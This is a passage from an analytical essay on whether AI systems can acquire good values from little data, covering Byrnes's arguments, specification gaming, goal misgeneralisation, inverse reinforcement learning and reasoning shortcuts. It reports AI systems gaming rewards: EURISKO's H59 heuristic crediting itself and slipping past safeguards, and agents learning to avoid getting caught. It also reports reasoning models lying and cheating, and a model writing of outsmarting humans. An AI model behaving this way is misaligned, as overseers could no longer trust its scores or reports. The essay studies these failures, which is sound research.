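| Stage | Probability of a correct proof (Byrnes's guess) | Gain |
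|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 bits |
| After reinforcement learning from ratings | 1% | 3 bits |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 30% | 5 bits |

None of these probabilities was measured. Byrnes uses them to argue that pretraining supplies nearly all the information needed to find the proof among an astronomical number of possible texts, and that later training mostly makes some of the model's existing patterns more common. On his own numbers, pretraining contributes 95% of the bits, not 99%. But 10⁻⁵⁰ is far too high for a random network. If it picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would write a given 100-token proof with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. A more realistic starting probability would probably put pretraining's share above 99%.

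Byrnes also points to post-training methods. Reinforcement learning from ratings takes far less computing power than pretraining, and often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers takes more, but he believes most of that computing power goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing weights. His view is consistent with the finding that base models, given enough attempts, solve problems at least as often as their post-trained versions. He allows for some exceptions, since a network can generalise from human text in very unhuman ways, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did when it made death threats.

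However, a few bits can strongly affect a model's motives. Five bits are enough to pick out one pattern in 32, so if one in 32 of the ways a pretrained model might do a task involves cheating, and cheating gets the best score, five bits of selection could make cheating the usual way. Similarly, in the experiment with trading crews, a small number of fine-tuning examples largely overrode a motive learned from documents. So even if pretraining supplies almost all of a model's ability, it may not determine what the model uses that ability for.

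### Watching without wanting

Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI could watch people at length and learn only facts. In his example, someone watching Ahmed queue for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants, that the queue leads to ice cream, and that nobody minds him standing there. These facts give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Understanding what other people want doesn't make an observer want it too, since hunters and soldiers also think about what their targets want and believe.

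Byrnes thinks most people find such a mind hard to imagine because they have innate social drives, such as feeling sorry for someone who looks sad and wanting to fit in with the people around them. Without these drives, he argues, a capable reward learner would treat people like any other complicated mechanism in its surroundings, as something to exploit. It might still act kindly as long as that served its goals.

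Byrnes reaches the same conclusion by a different argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence). He argues that an AI able to found companies or invent new sciences could, in practice, find the right actions in only two ways. It could imitate skilled people, or it could have preferences about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. By default, such a search uses any means that work. An AI with the objective of making someone happy can end up drugging her, and one given a rule against lying ends up following a rule against getting caught. Byrnes doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know, so he expects any superintelligence to depend on consequentialism, even if developers build it out of a language model.

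### Meeting the letter of a reward

If a system's aims come from its reward, someone has to write a reward that makes the system care about people for their own sake. Byrnes says nobody knows how to do this. His claim directly challenges premise 2, that designers can correctly supply what the data no longer supplies.

One well-documented difficulty is specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective but misses its purpose, as when a student copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a standard example from reinforcement learning, in which the company trained a system on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and doesn't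 directly reward progress around it. The system found a place where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly, catching fire and ramming other boats. According to *Specification Gaming*, an online explainer, it scored about 20% more than human players and never finished a race.

Explicit symbols do not remove the problem. Before he started Cyc, Doug Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program with no neural network. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored every concept as a record with labelled slots. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, were records too, so one heuristic could modify another or create new ones. A slot called Worth held a score from 0 to 1,000 for how useful a concept or heuristic had been.

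Lenat used the program to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game with a very long rulebook. He entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and had the program simulate battles. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the number of battles at about 10,000. The fleet won the 1981 national championship, although nobody on the project had played the game before.

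Much of the strength of EURISKO's fleet came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit still left enough crew. The fleet also included a tiny boat that no ordinary enemy ship could hit. If the fleet was losing, every other ship could withdraw for repairs while this boat held the line. The organisers changed the rules, but a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

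These loopholes suited Lenat, whose aim was to win, but the program also found one in his own scoring system. A new heuristic called H59 reached a Worth of 999, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. He monitored it and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. Such tricks were hard to prevent because heuristics had access to the whole program, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually moved a small part of the code out of their reach, which protected that code but did not make Worth a better measure of usefulness. Another heuristic called for the removal of every heuristic the program had created, but fortunately it was one of the first removed.

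EURISKO also offers some evidence that explicit systems are easier to align. Lenat could examine the rule H59, and once he did, he knew exactly what was wrong. But he also went through the program's results about every 12 hours of running time, removed heuristics he thought invalid, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win. People could hardly supervise a much faster program this closely.

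Designers could use a trained network to supply the reward, as they do for language models, instead of writing it by hand. Byrnes thinks this works for language models only because developers train against it only lightly. If they train against it too much, the model learns to produce strange outputs that score well, such as one word repeated endlessly, and becomes less capable. A powerful planner would instead find effective ways to get a high score. Since raters can penalise only the misconduct they notice, he expects the planner to learn to avoid getting caught. Even a well-written reward may not be enough, because a system can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

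### Training without human-made problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reason without using any problems or solutions written by people, which sounds like a test of learning from reward alone. The model creates its own problems by writing a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The model is then given part of this record and has to work out the rest, by predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits several examples. The interpreter checks the answer.

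The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. It attempts each problem several times, and if *r* is the fraction of attempts that succeed,

reward for the problem = 1 − *r* if 0 < *r* < 1, and 0 otherwise.

The best problems are therefore hard but not impossible. The only example the team supplied was a trivial program that returns whatever it receives.

The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1, even though the model, which has 7 billion weights, had practised only on code. Its overall average for code and mathematics was 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, which gained less and occasionally wrote alarming things while reasoning. In one passage, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent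 humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such training still needs oversight.

Byrnes's argument seems to predict this result, but all the models in the experiment had already been pretrained on human text, and larger starting models gained more. The Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The alarming passage could also have come from the pretraining text, which contains many stories about scheming machines. The reward depended only on programs, inputs and outputs, so it is hard to see how it could have taught the model to write about outsmarting humans, though it may have weakened habits that usually keep such text out of the model's answers. Counting such passages before and after the training would help settle the question.

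The experiment is more informative about rewards. Zhao and colleagues chose problems whose answers a computer can check, in part because models can exploit weaknesses in a learned reward. But their formula for rewarding useful problems also has a weakness. It would give a reward of about 0.9 to a problem that the model can solve only by guessing, with a one in ten chance of being right, even though the model would learn nothing from it.

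### Could a fast learner still imitate?

Byrnes's argument is about systems that learn without imitation, but a system that learns from few examples can still imitate, as pretrained language models do. Developers could add better planning and reward learning to such a model and keep what it learned from human text. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to *Foom & Doom 2* that if a MuZero-like approach does become dominant, it will probably use language models as components. He also expects current methods, such as training on human feedback and interpretability, to carry over. The argument doesn't apply to curated pretraining, since a network trained on carefully chosen text is still imitating.

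Byrnes doubts that the influence of imitation would last. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would develop new sciences and technologies, as humanity did after the Stone Age. The models would have to build one new field on top of another without human input, so solving hard problems that people had already posed would not count. Byrnes considers this impossible for language models as we know them. If developers did make it possible, he argues, the models would have to keep updating their weights, and something would have to select which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up unless there were a reliable test of success, but passing that test would then become the system's objective, and continued learning would gradually dilute whatever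 had come from human text.

One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that an AI based on a language model would stay decent if developers kept training its character as it learned, and noted that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values. Another asked why a model could not learn by imitation how people invent things. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying an area of mathematics, but not the way the person changes during that month, or at least not well enough to do the same in a field that nobody has invented yet. There is little direct evidence for either side because the systems they disagree about do not exist yet.

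The contrast between imitation and reward has also weakened, because leading language models now rely more on reinforcement learning. Byrnes accepts this and thinks it makes them more dangerous. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into lasting kindness, kindness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and incoherent or bad-tempered behaviour. He argues that training on ratings removes most of the third kind, but raters cannot tell the two kinds of kindness apart. Rewards for completing tasks then favour whatever succeeds, including deceit. He cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models. Some early training tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating, and he expects developers to fix these, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate the effect entirely.

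This part of his argument can already be tested. If he is right, models should become less trustworthy as the share of reward training grows, unless developers also improve the training. So far, the evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's experiment with documents about good and bad AI, reinforcement learning improved behaviour on most of the chat tests. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) was surprised by how capable Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, had become while remaining friendly and open to correction. The interview also covers the idea that reward training adds only a "thin layer" of consequentialism to current models. If so, their friendliness is no evidence against Byrnes. It is also hard to rule out deceit that users and tests have missed.

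### Kindness from innate drives

Children learn the norms of their community from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. Byrnes thinks this is because they start with a strong prior, namely innate drives that make other people's feelings and approval matter to them. An AI would need something similar to acquire decent values from little data.

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience and AI researcher, describes Byrnes's theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. The theory divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the neocortex and starts out with little useful knowledge, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution has largely fixed. The steering part supplies the rewards, but it cannot represent many of the things that people find rewarding or painful. For example, a scientist feels ashamed when he makes a mistake in front of a colleague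 he admires, even though his brainstem has no concept of a scientist.

Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors bridge this gap. Each learns to predict one reaction of the steering part from the activity of the learning part. Laughter, for example, may begin as an inborn response to slight signs of danger in a safe situation, such as tickling. A circuit that learns to predict laughter can later respond to more abstract situations, such as a joke or an awkward moment. In this way, a simple, fixed signal can become attached to ideas that evolution could not have built in.

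Some evidence supports the theory. Asterisk cites a 2023 study of mice that found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory expects most of the inborn complexity. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song of an older tutor. The brain suppresses this response when the bird sings to a mate. Songbirds imitate their tutors through an innate reward for doing so, which shows that imitation and learning from reward are not always separate. None of this shows which circuits produce human kindness. Marblestone thinks it may take huge brain-mapping projects to find out, and he warns that the answer might not carry over to a superintelligent AI.

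Byrnes guesses that the human genome builds in compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. If so, designers might one day write a similar reward for an AI that people could inspect. This would be a strong argument for explicit design, although the code would specify only the drives, and the resulting values would still depend on what the system experienced. Human drives are not an ideal model, because the wish to fit in can make people cruel. Byrnes imagines, for example, that a typical onlooker might mock Ahmed as a loser.

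Byrnes is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, partly because he thinks programmers will have more direct control than evolution had. Evolution could shape people's behaviour only through their drives, which then influenced what they learned to want. Programmers will be able to write the drives themselves, though they don't yet know what to write. Byrnes also thinks an advanced AI could care about more than final outcomes. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be one, rather than treating friendship as a rule to get around. If AIs can have such preferences, designers may not need to give them a perfect picture of a good future. An AI might instead hand power to people or some institution, although Byrnes notes that this could end in a permanent dictatorship.

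A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* objected that preferences of this kind might disappear when an AI builds its successor. An AI that wants more people to live has a reason to make its successor unwilling to commit murder, but an AI that is merely unwilling to commit murder itself has no particular reason to do so. Byrnes replied that an AI could want people to keep power at every moment, not just to have it in the end. Such an AI would have a reason to pass this preference on, and no reason to lock people up for their safety and return power to them later. He offered this as an illustration, not a plan, and nobody knows how to write a reward that would produce such an AI.

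## Learning values from few examples

If nobody can write a reward that makes an AI care about people, developers could instead show it examples of good and bad conduct and let it infer the rest. People would have to check every example, so an AI that needed only a few would save them work. But an AI that learns from fewer examples relies more on its prior, and a few examples may not reveal that the prior is wrong.

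### What a small training set assumes

A learner with no prior cannot learn from examples. Suppose it has to judge whether actions are acceptable, and it starts out treating every possible combination of verdicts as equally likely. After a hundred verdicts, the next action is acceptable in half of the remaining combinations and unacceptable in the other half, so the learner is still guessing. To do better, it has to rule out some combinations in advance, or at least consider them less likely.

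Learning theory can put a number on this. Let *H* be the set of rules the learner is willing to consider, and assume that one of them is correct. The learner sees *m* randomly chosen cases with the right verdicts and picks any rule that fits them all. *Lecture-06*, a set of course notes, gives a number of cases that is always enough:

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

Here |*H*| is the number of rules, ε is the highest error rate on new cases that the designers will accept, and δ is the highest chance they will accept of getting a rule with an error rate above ε. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases fits *m* random cases with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than exp(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits is at most |*H*| exp(−ε*m*), and the formula keeps this below δ.

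With ε and δ both at 0.05, a learner choosing among a million rules needs about 336 examples, and one choosing among a thousand needs about 198. Ruling out 99.9% of the rules in advance therefore reduces the number needed by only 138. That reduction isn't worth it if the designers excluded the right values, because the learner can then never do better than the best remaining rule. The problem may also go undetected, since a rule that is wrong in 1% of cases still has about a 14% chance of fitting all 198 examples.

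The formula also counts every mistake equally, so the 5% of cases that a learner gets wrong could include every case where someone might die. It holds only if new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Alignment requires good behaviour in situations that training did not cover, where the formula gives no guarantee.

### Goals that fit the same data

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this last problem. For two possible goals A and B and training data D, Bayes' rule gives

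P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The final fraction is the prior odds, meaning how much more likely the learner considered A than B before it saw any data. If both goals call for the same action in every training case, the data are equally likely under both, and the odds don't change. A learner that starts at nine to one in favour of the wrong goal will still be at nine to one after a million such cases. But if the verdicts are right 95% of the time, one correct verdict on a case where the goals disagree multiplies the odds by 19 in favour of the right goal. The learner would then consider the right goal about twice as likely as the wrong one.

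Neural networks run into the same difficulty, although they do not calculate with Bayes' rule. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. Nothing was wrong with this reward, unlike the one in OpenAI's boat race, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the trained agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill but was using it for the wrong goal.

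Even when *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 different training levels, the agent got the coin in only 59.1% of the changed levels. A player that moved right at random, jumping now and then, got it in 55.5%, because the coin is sometimes in its path.

A little variety in the coin's position helped much more. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese. The cheese was at first always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go there. It kept relying on location until the researchers placed the cheese anywhere within a quite large area around the corner.

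What a network learns in such cases depends on its own tendencies. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. "Find the line" and "find the yellow thing" fitted the training data equally well, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the training method. Designers usually don't know about such tendencies in advance, but they need to if they want a system to learn from few examples.

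Researchers have since tried to make agents less dependent on luck. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning on the changed levels without receiving any reward there, and it did go back for the coin. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so a rare level where two goals call for different behaviour hardly affects the result. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the worst regret instead, which is the largest gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training maximises average reward but not when it minimises the worst regret. In experiments with small grid worlds, existing methods based on regret were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal solution. The method still needs levels where the goals differ and a correct reward for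 them, and both may be hard to supply for human values.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show how the problem can arise even when every training label is correct. Suppose developers use an engineer's verdicts to train an AI to say whether computer code is correct. The AI could learn to report whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer is always right during training, both goals give the same answers there, but they differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't favor any of the agents that do perfectly in training may produce the one that predicts the engineer. The outcome is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, because only an agent that copies the mistakes gets the highest score. In an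 experiment mentioned in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were right but no better at getting them right, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

The theorem assumes that the training method is indifferent between solutions. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, so a good prior could still lead to the honest agent. Friedl and colleagues also suggest using interpretability tools to give feedback on what a system believes, since the theorem covers only feedback on its behaviour.

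In language models, pretraining can supply the prior, as the documents did in the experiment with trading crews. Fine-tuning overturned that prior when 2% of the examples favoured profit, the same share that was enough to teach the CoinRun agent the right goal. Baines and colleagues also varied how much it cost to follow the charter. The model trained on those examples followed the charter less as the cost rose, whereas a model trained without them kept following it at about the same rate. In a version with reinforcement learning, a model that reasoned in writing often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

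### Inferring values from behaviour

A learner could also infer what people want from what they do. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, involves finding a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. But people make mistakes, so the learner has to work out both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. For example, someone who loses at chess may have tried to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose.

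Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their biases. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and *p* is a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly that behaviour. For example, if a woman eats lunch every day, the following explanations all fit her behaviour perfectly.

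| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be fed, among other things | Fairly sensibly, with ordinary human biases |
| The exact opposite | By doing the reverse of what would be sensible |
| Nothing | By following fixed habits, whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | By taking the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what she does at each moment | By taking the action with the lowest immediate reward |

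When several theories fit the data, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and by this measure the absurd explanations are very simple. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the woman's behaviour, and a program that has it needs only a few more lines to add a reward of zero, or of one point for whatever she does. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so an explanation in which she wants to starve is about as simple as one in which she wants to eat.

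A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to describe human biases precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The explanation would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle disagreements, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational.

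This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward take little code. Even without the conjecture, if simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, a learner that relies on it could work against everything she wants.

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. In people, they might come from innate drives like those in Byrnes's theory. An AI's designers would have to supply them in some other way, which directly challenges premise 2. The difficulty also affects learners with a lot of data, because more observations do not help.

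Human text may offer a practical way around this problem, since it contains many explanations of why people did things, such as "she snapped at him because she was tired" or "he lied to spare her feelings". A network that learns to predict such text learns a lot about how people distinguish wishes from mistakes. The theorem still holds, because writing is also behaviour, and someone still has to assume that writers usually mean what they write. That assumption seems much safer than a general preference for short programs.

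*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that inverse reinforcement learning represents values as a reward function, which reduces them to a single scale and loses the relations between them. Someone who runs to stay fit may switch to swimming when her knee hurts, while someone who runs to spend time with a friend may suggest a walk. If a learner records only that both like running, it will need new examples to predict what they do next. On this view, better structure could reduce the amount of data a learner needs without simply ruling out possible values. This is one of the more promising ideas for building explicit knowledge into AI, although the learner would still have to find out how a particular person's values are structured.

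### Do human-like concepts help?

The lesson a learner draws from a few examples depends on which things it treats as similar. A child who learns that stealing sweets is wrong will probably guess that stealing a toy is wrong too, because the two acts seem alike. A learner that grouped actions by the number of letters in their descriptions would draw different lessons from the same scolding. Research on representational alignment measures how closely a system's judgments of similarity match people's. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths found that models with more human-like representations often learn better from few examples and cope better with unfamiliar data.

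Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether this also helps with values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and asked people to rate how moral each was from 0 to 100. They also had people and a range of language models judge how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then used one model's similarity judgments to predict each action's score from the scores of similar actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions and received that action's human rating, with random noise added, as its reward. The program trained on 25 actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

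Programs that used more human-like similarity judgments chose better actions and took fewer immoral ones, both while learning and on the new actions. In simulations where the team deliberately corrupted the similarity judgments, the correlation between average reward and how closely the corrupted judgments matched the correct ones was 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the type of program. If the match was too poor, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity.

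The team then repeated the test for ten human values, including honesty and fairness, and found much the same pattern for all except the difficulty of an action. For difficulty, human-like judgments made practice somewhat safer but did not clearly help with new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on the person. As a control, the team rewarded the program for choosing actions with long descriptions. Human similarity judgments were not the best guide to description length, so they are not better for every task.

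This is decent evidence that a suitable prior makes values easier to learn, but the setting was very simple. The program saw only 25 different actions in practice, and it received feedback 1,000 times, which is more than most users would put up with. All the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. The program received human approval directly as its reward, so the experiment shows how well it could learn what people approve of, but not whether a more capable system would be motivated to act on that knowledge.

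Wynn and colleagues gave the same task to nine large language models, which had already learned most of what it required. Most took fewer than one immoral action on average. The link between human-like similarity judgments and average reward almost vanished, with a correlation of only 0.1, presumably because all the models did so well.

### A thousand examples on top of pretraining

*LIMA* (2023) is the best-known case for small data sets in alignment. It fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained language model, on just 1,000 prompts and answers. It used varied prompts, mostly taken from question-and-answer forums or written by hand, and answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. According to *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged the resulting model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

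*LIMA* explains this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to answer users in. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align it. But *LIMA* uses "alignment" in a much narrower sense than getting an AI to pursue what people intend in unfamiliar situations. A thousand good answers can show a model how a polite assistant writes, but few of them are likely to involve a choice between honesty and finishing a task.

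Later researchers have questioned the hypothesis even in this narrow sense. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that the success of small data sets shows only that light methods work to some degree. It also notes that prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards can easily undo its alignment. Other critics found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning.

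Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis precise enough to test. They asked how much information someone has to add to a model before it reaches a given score on a task. If θ stands for the model's weights, the complexity of reaching a score of at least *s* is

C(*s* | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least *s* when it can use θ.

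Such a program might contain a prompt, some examples for fine-tuning, or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible length, so the team tried many programs and recorded the shortest they found, which gives an upper limit.

On a test of school mathematics, the three pretrained models began with scores between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. With 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph in a standard image collection, the score reached 78.4%. Most of the improvement took very little information, though the critics are right that the last few points can take far more.

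The adaptation needed little data because the network was already pretrained. The team also tried to adapt a network with 7 billion weights that still had its random starting values. Its best score on the mathematics test was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the same network after pretraining. On a test of following instructions, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. Pretraining had used terabytes of data, so at least for these abilities, using a small data set at the alignment stage depends on using a very large one earlier. These results don't show whether a model with far less pretraining, such as those in the BabyLM contest, could be adapted with as little data.

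Ordinary post-training made the models even easier to adapt. The pretrained 7-billion-weight model needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score, but after post-training, anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. This may be partly because the post-training data included practice material for both tests.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the length of the finished program, not the number of examples people have to provide. Finding that program could take a large data set and many attempts. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction-following, and deliberately wrote of "adapting" models to avoid confusion with alignment in the AI safety sense. No comparable measurement exists for honesty or concern for people's welfare, and motives are much harder to check than mathematics scores. The experiments with documents about well-behaved AI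 suggest that pretraining influences such traits too.

If a few kilobytes are enough to turn a pretrained model into a helpful assistant, a similarly small amount of data may also be enough to make it harmful. For example, some models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice. A learner that hadn't already learned so many human characters might be harder to corrupt in this way, but its designers would also need far more than a thousand examples to teach it decent behaviour.

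## Whether explicit concepts mean what their names say

Designers who can't convey what they want through a few examples could write part of it down instead. They might give a driving system the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" and a rule to stop for either, and leave it to learn only what pedestrians and red lights look like. The rule doesn't settle what the system responds to, because it doesn't define these names for the network that processes the images. Connecting symbols to the things they stand for, which AI researchers call symbol grounding, is harder than it seems.

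### From image to concepts to answer

Most research on this problem is about neurosymbolic predictors. In these systems, a neural network turns an input *x*, such as a dashcam image, into concepts *c*, and a set of rules *K* turns the concepts into an answer *y*. Developers write the rules, but they usually train the network only on inputs and correct answers, because labelling the concepts in every image is expensive. The network therefore has to learn the concepts from whether the final answers are correct.

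The best-known example is DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. In simplified form, it computes

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ_*c* u_K(*y* | *c*) p(*c* | *x*).

The network outputs p(*c* | *x*), the probability of each combination of concepts given the image. The term u_K(*y* | *c*) splits probability evenly among the answers that the rules allow for that combination and gives every other answer zero.

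Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. The car may go only if neither is present, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92. Training adjusts the network but not the rules.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Now suppose the network reports a red light whenever it sees a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The car still stops whenever it should. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, meaning a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible but whose concepts differ from the intended ones. More training of the same kind doesn't help, because the answers are already correct.

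Marra and colleagues describe an extreme case. A network receives three images of handwritten digits, and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy this perfectly by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

Reasoning shortcuts are not always harmful. In their survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (revised August 2026), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that shortcuts don't reduce the accuracy of the answers or their consistency with the rules. Someone who only wants correct answers under familiar conditions may never notice one. They become harmful when people use the concepts for another task. If engineers put the car's network into an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also drive on when a pedestrian is in the road, because the network labels pedestrians as red lights.

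The explanations are wrong too. If the car stops for a pedestrian, its record of the decision will cite a red light. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be unreliable for the same reason.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues proved a theorem that gives the number of shortcuts in a task. Let *g* be the true combination of concepts in an image, and let β(*g*) be the answer that the rules give for it. A mapping α states which combination the network reports for each true one. The number of mappings that give perfect answers is

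Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* that occurs in training},

where A is the set of mappings the network can learn, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The intended mapping, α(*g*) = *g*, always passes, so the number of shortcuts is one less than this sum.

The theorem assumes that an image determines its true concepts, so images with the same concepts differ only in style, such as lighting. It also assumes that the rules give exactly one answer for each combination of concepts. The proof also assumes the rules are correct, and it counts only mappings that always report the same concepts for the same true combination. Mixtures of these mappings can also give perfect answers, so the total number of shortcuts can be infinite.

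Suppose all four combinations of the car's two yes/no concepts occur in training. When the street is clear, the car must go, and it goes only if the report is "neither". In each of the other three situations, the car must stop, and any of the other three reports makes it stop. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from situations to reports give perfect answers, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

Suppose the same network also has to give the right answers in all four situations for an ambulance, which may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians.

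| True situation | Car | Ambulance | Reports that fit the car's rule | Reports that fit both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | 1 | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | Go | 3 | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | 3 | 2 |
| Both | Stop | Stop | 3 | 2 |
| Possible mappings (product) | | | 27 | 4 |

The second task removes 23 of the 26 shortcuts, including the dangerous one. In the three that remain, the network always detects pedestrians, but when one is present it can be wrong about whether there is also a red light, which doesn't affect either vehicle's answer.

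The structure of the network can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose one module receives only the part of the image that could contain a pedestrian, and another receives only the traffic light. On a clear street, both have to output nothing. With a red light and no pedestrian, the pedestrian module again outputs nothing, so the light module has to output a red light or the car will not stop. The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian at a green light, so only the intended mapping is left, even without the ambulance.

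Without such help, the count grows extremely fast, because *M* combinations that share an answer multiply it by *M* to the power *M*. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues calculated that it is about 10⁹⁰³ for BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 yes/no concepts and four possible actions.

### What networks learn in practice

A huge number of possible shortcuts would matter little if training rarely led to one, so Marconato and colleagues tested how often it did with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and logic tensor networks. Semantic loss penalises a network during training when its concepts don't fit the rules and the right answer. After training, the network produces the answers itself. Logic tensor networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

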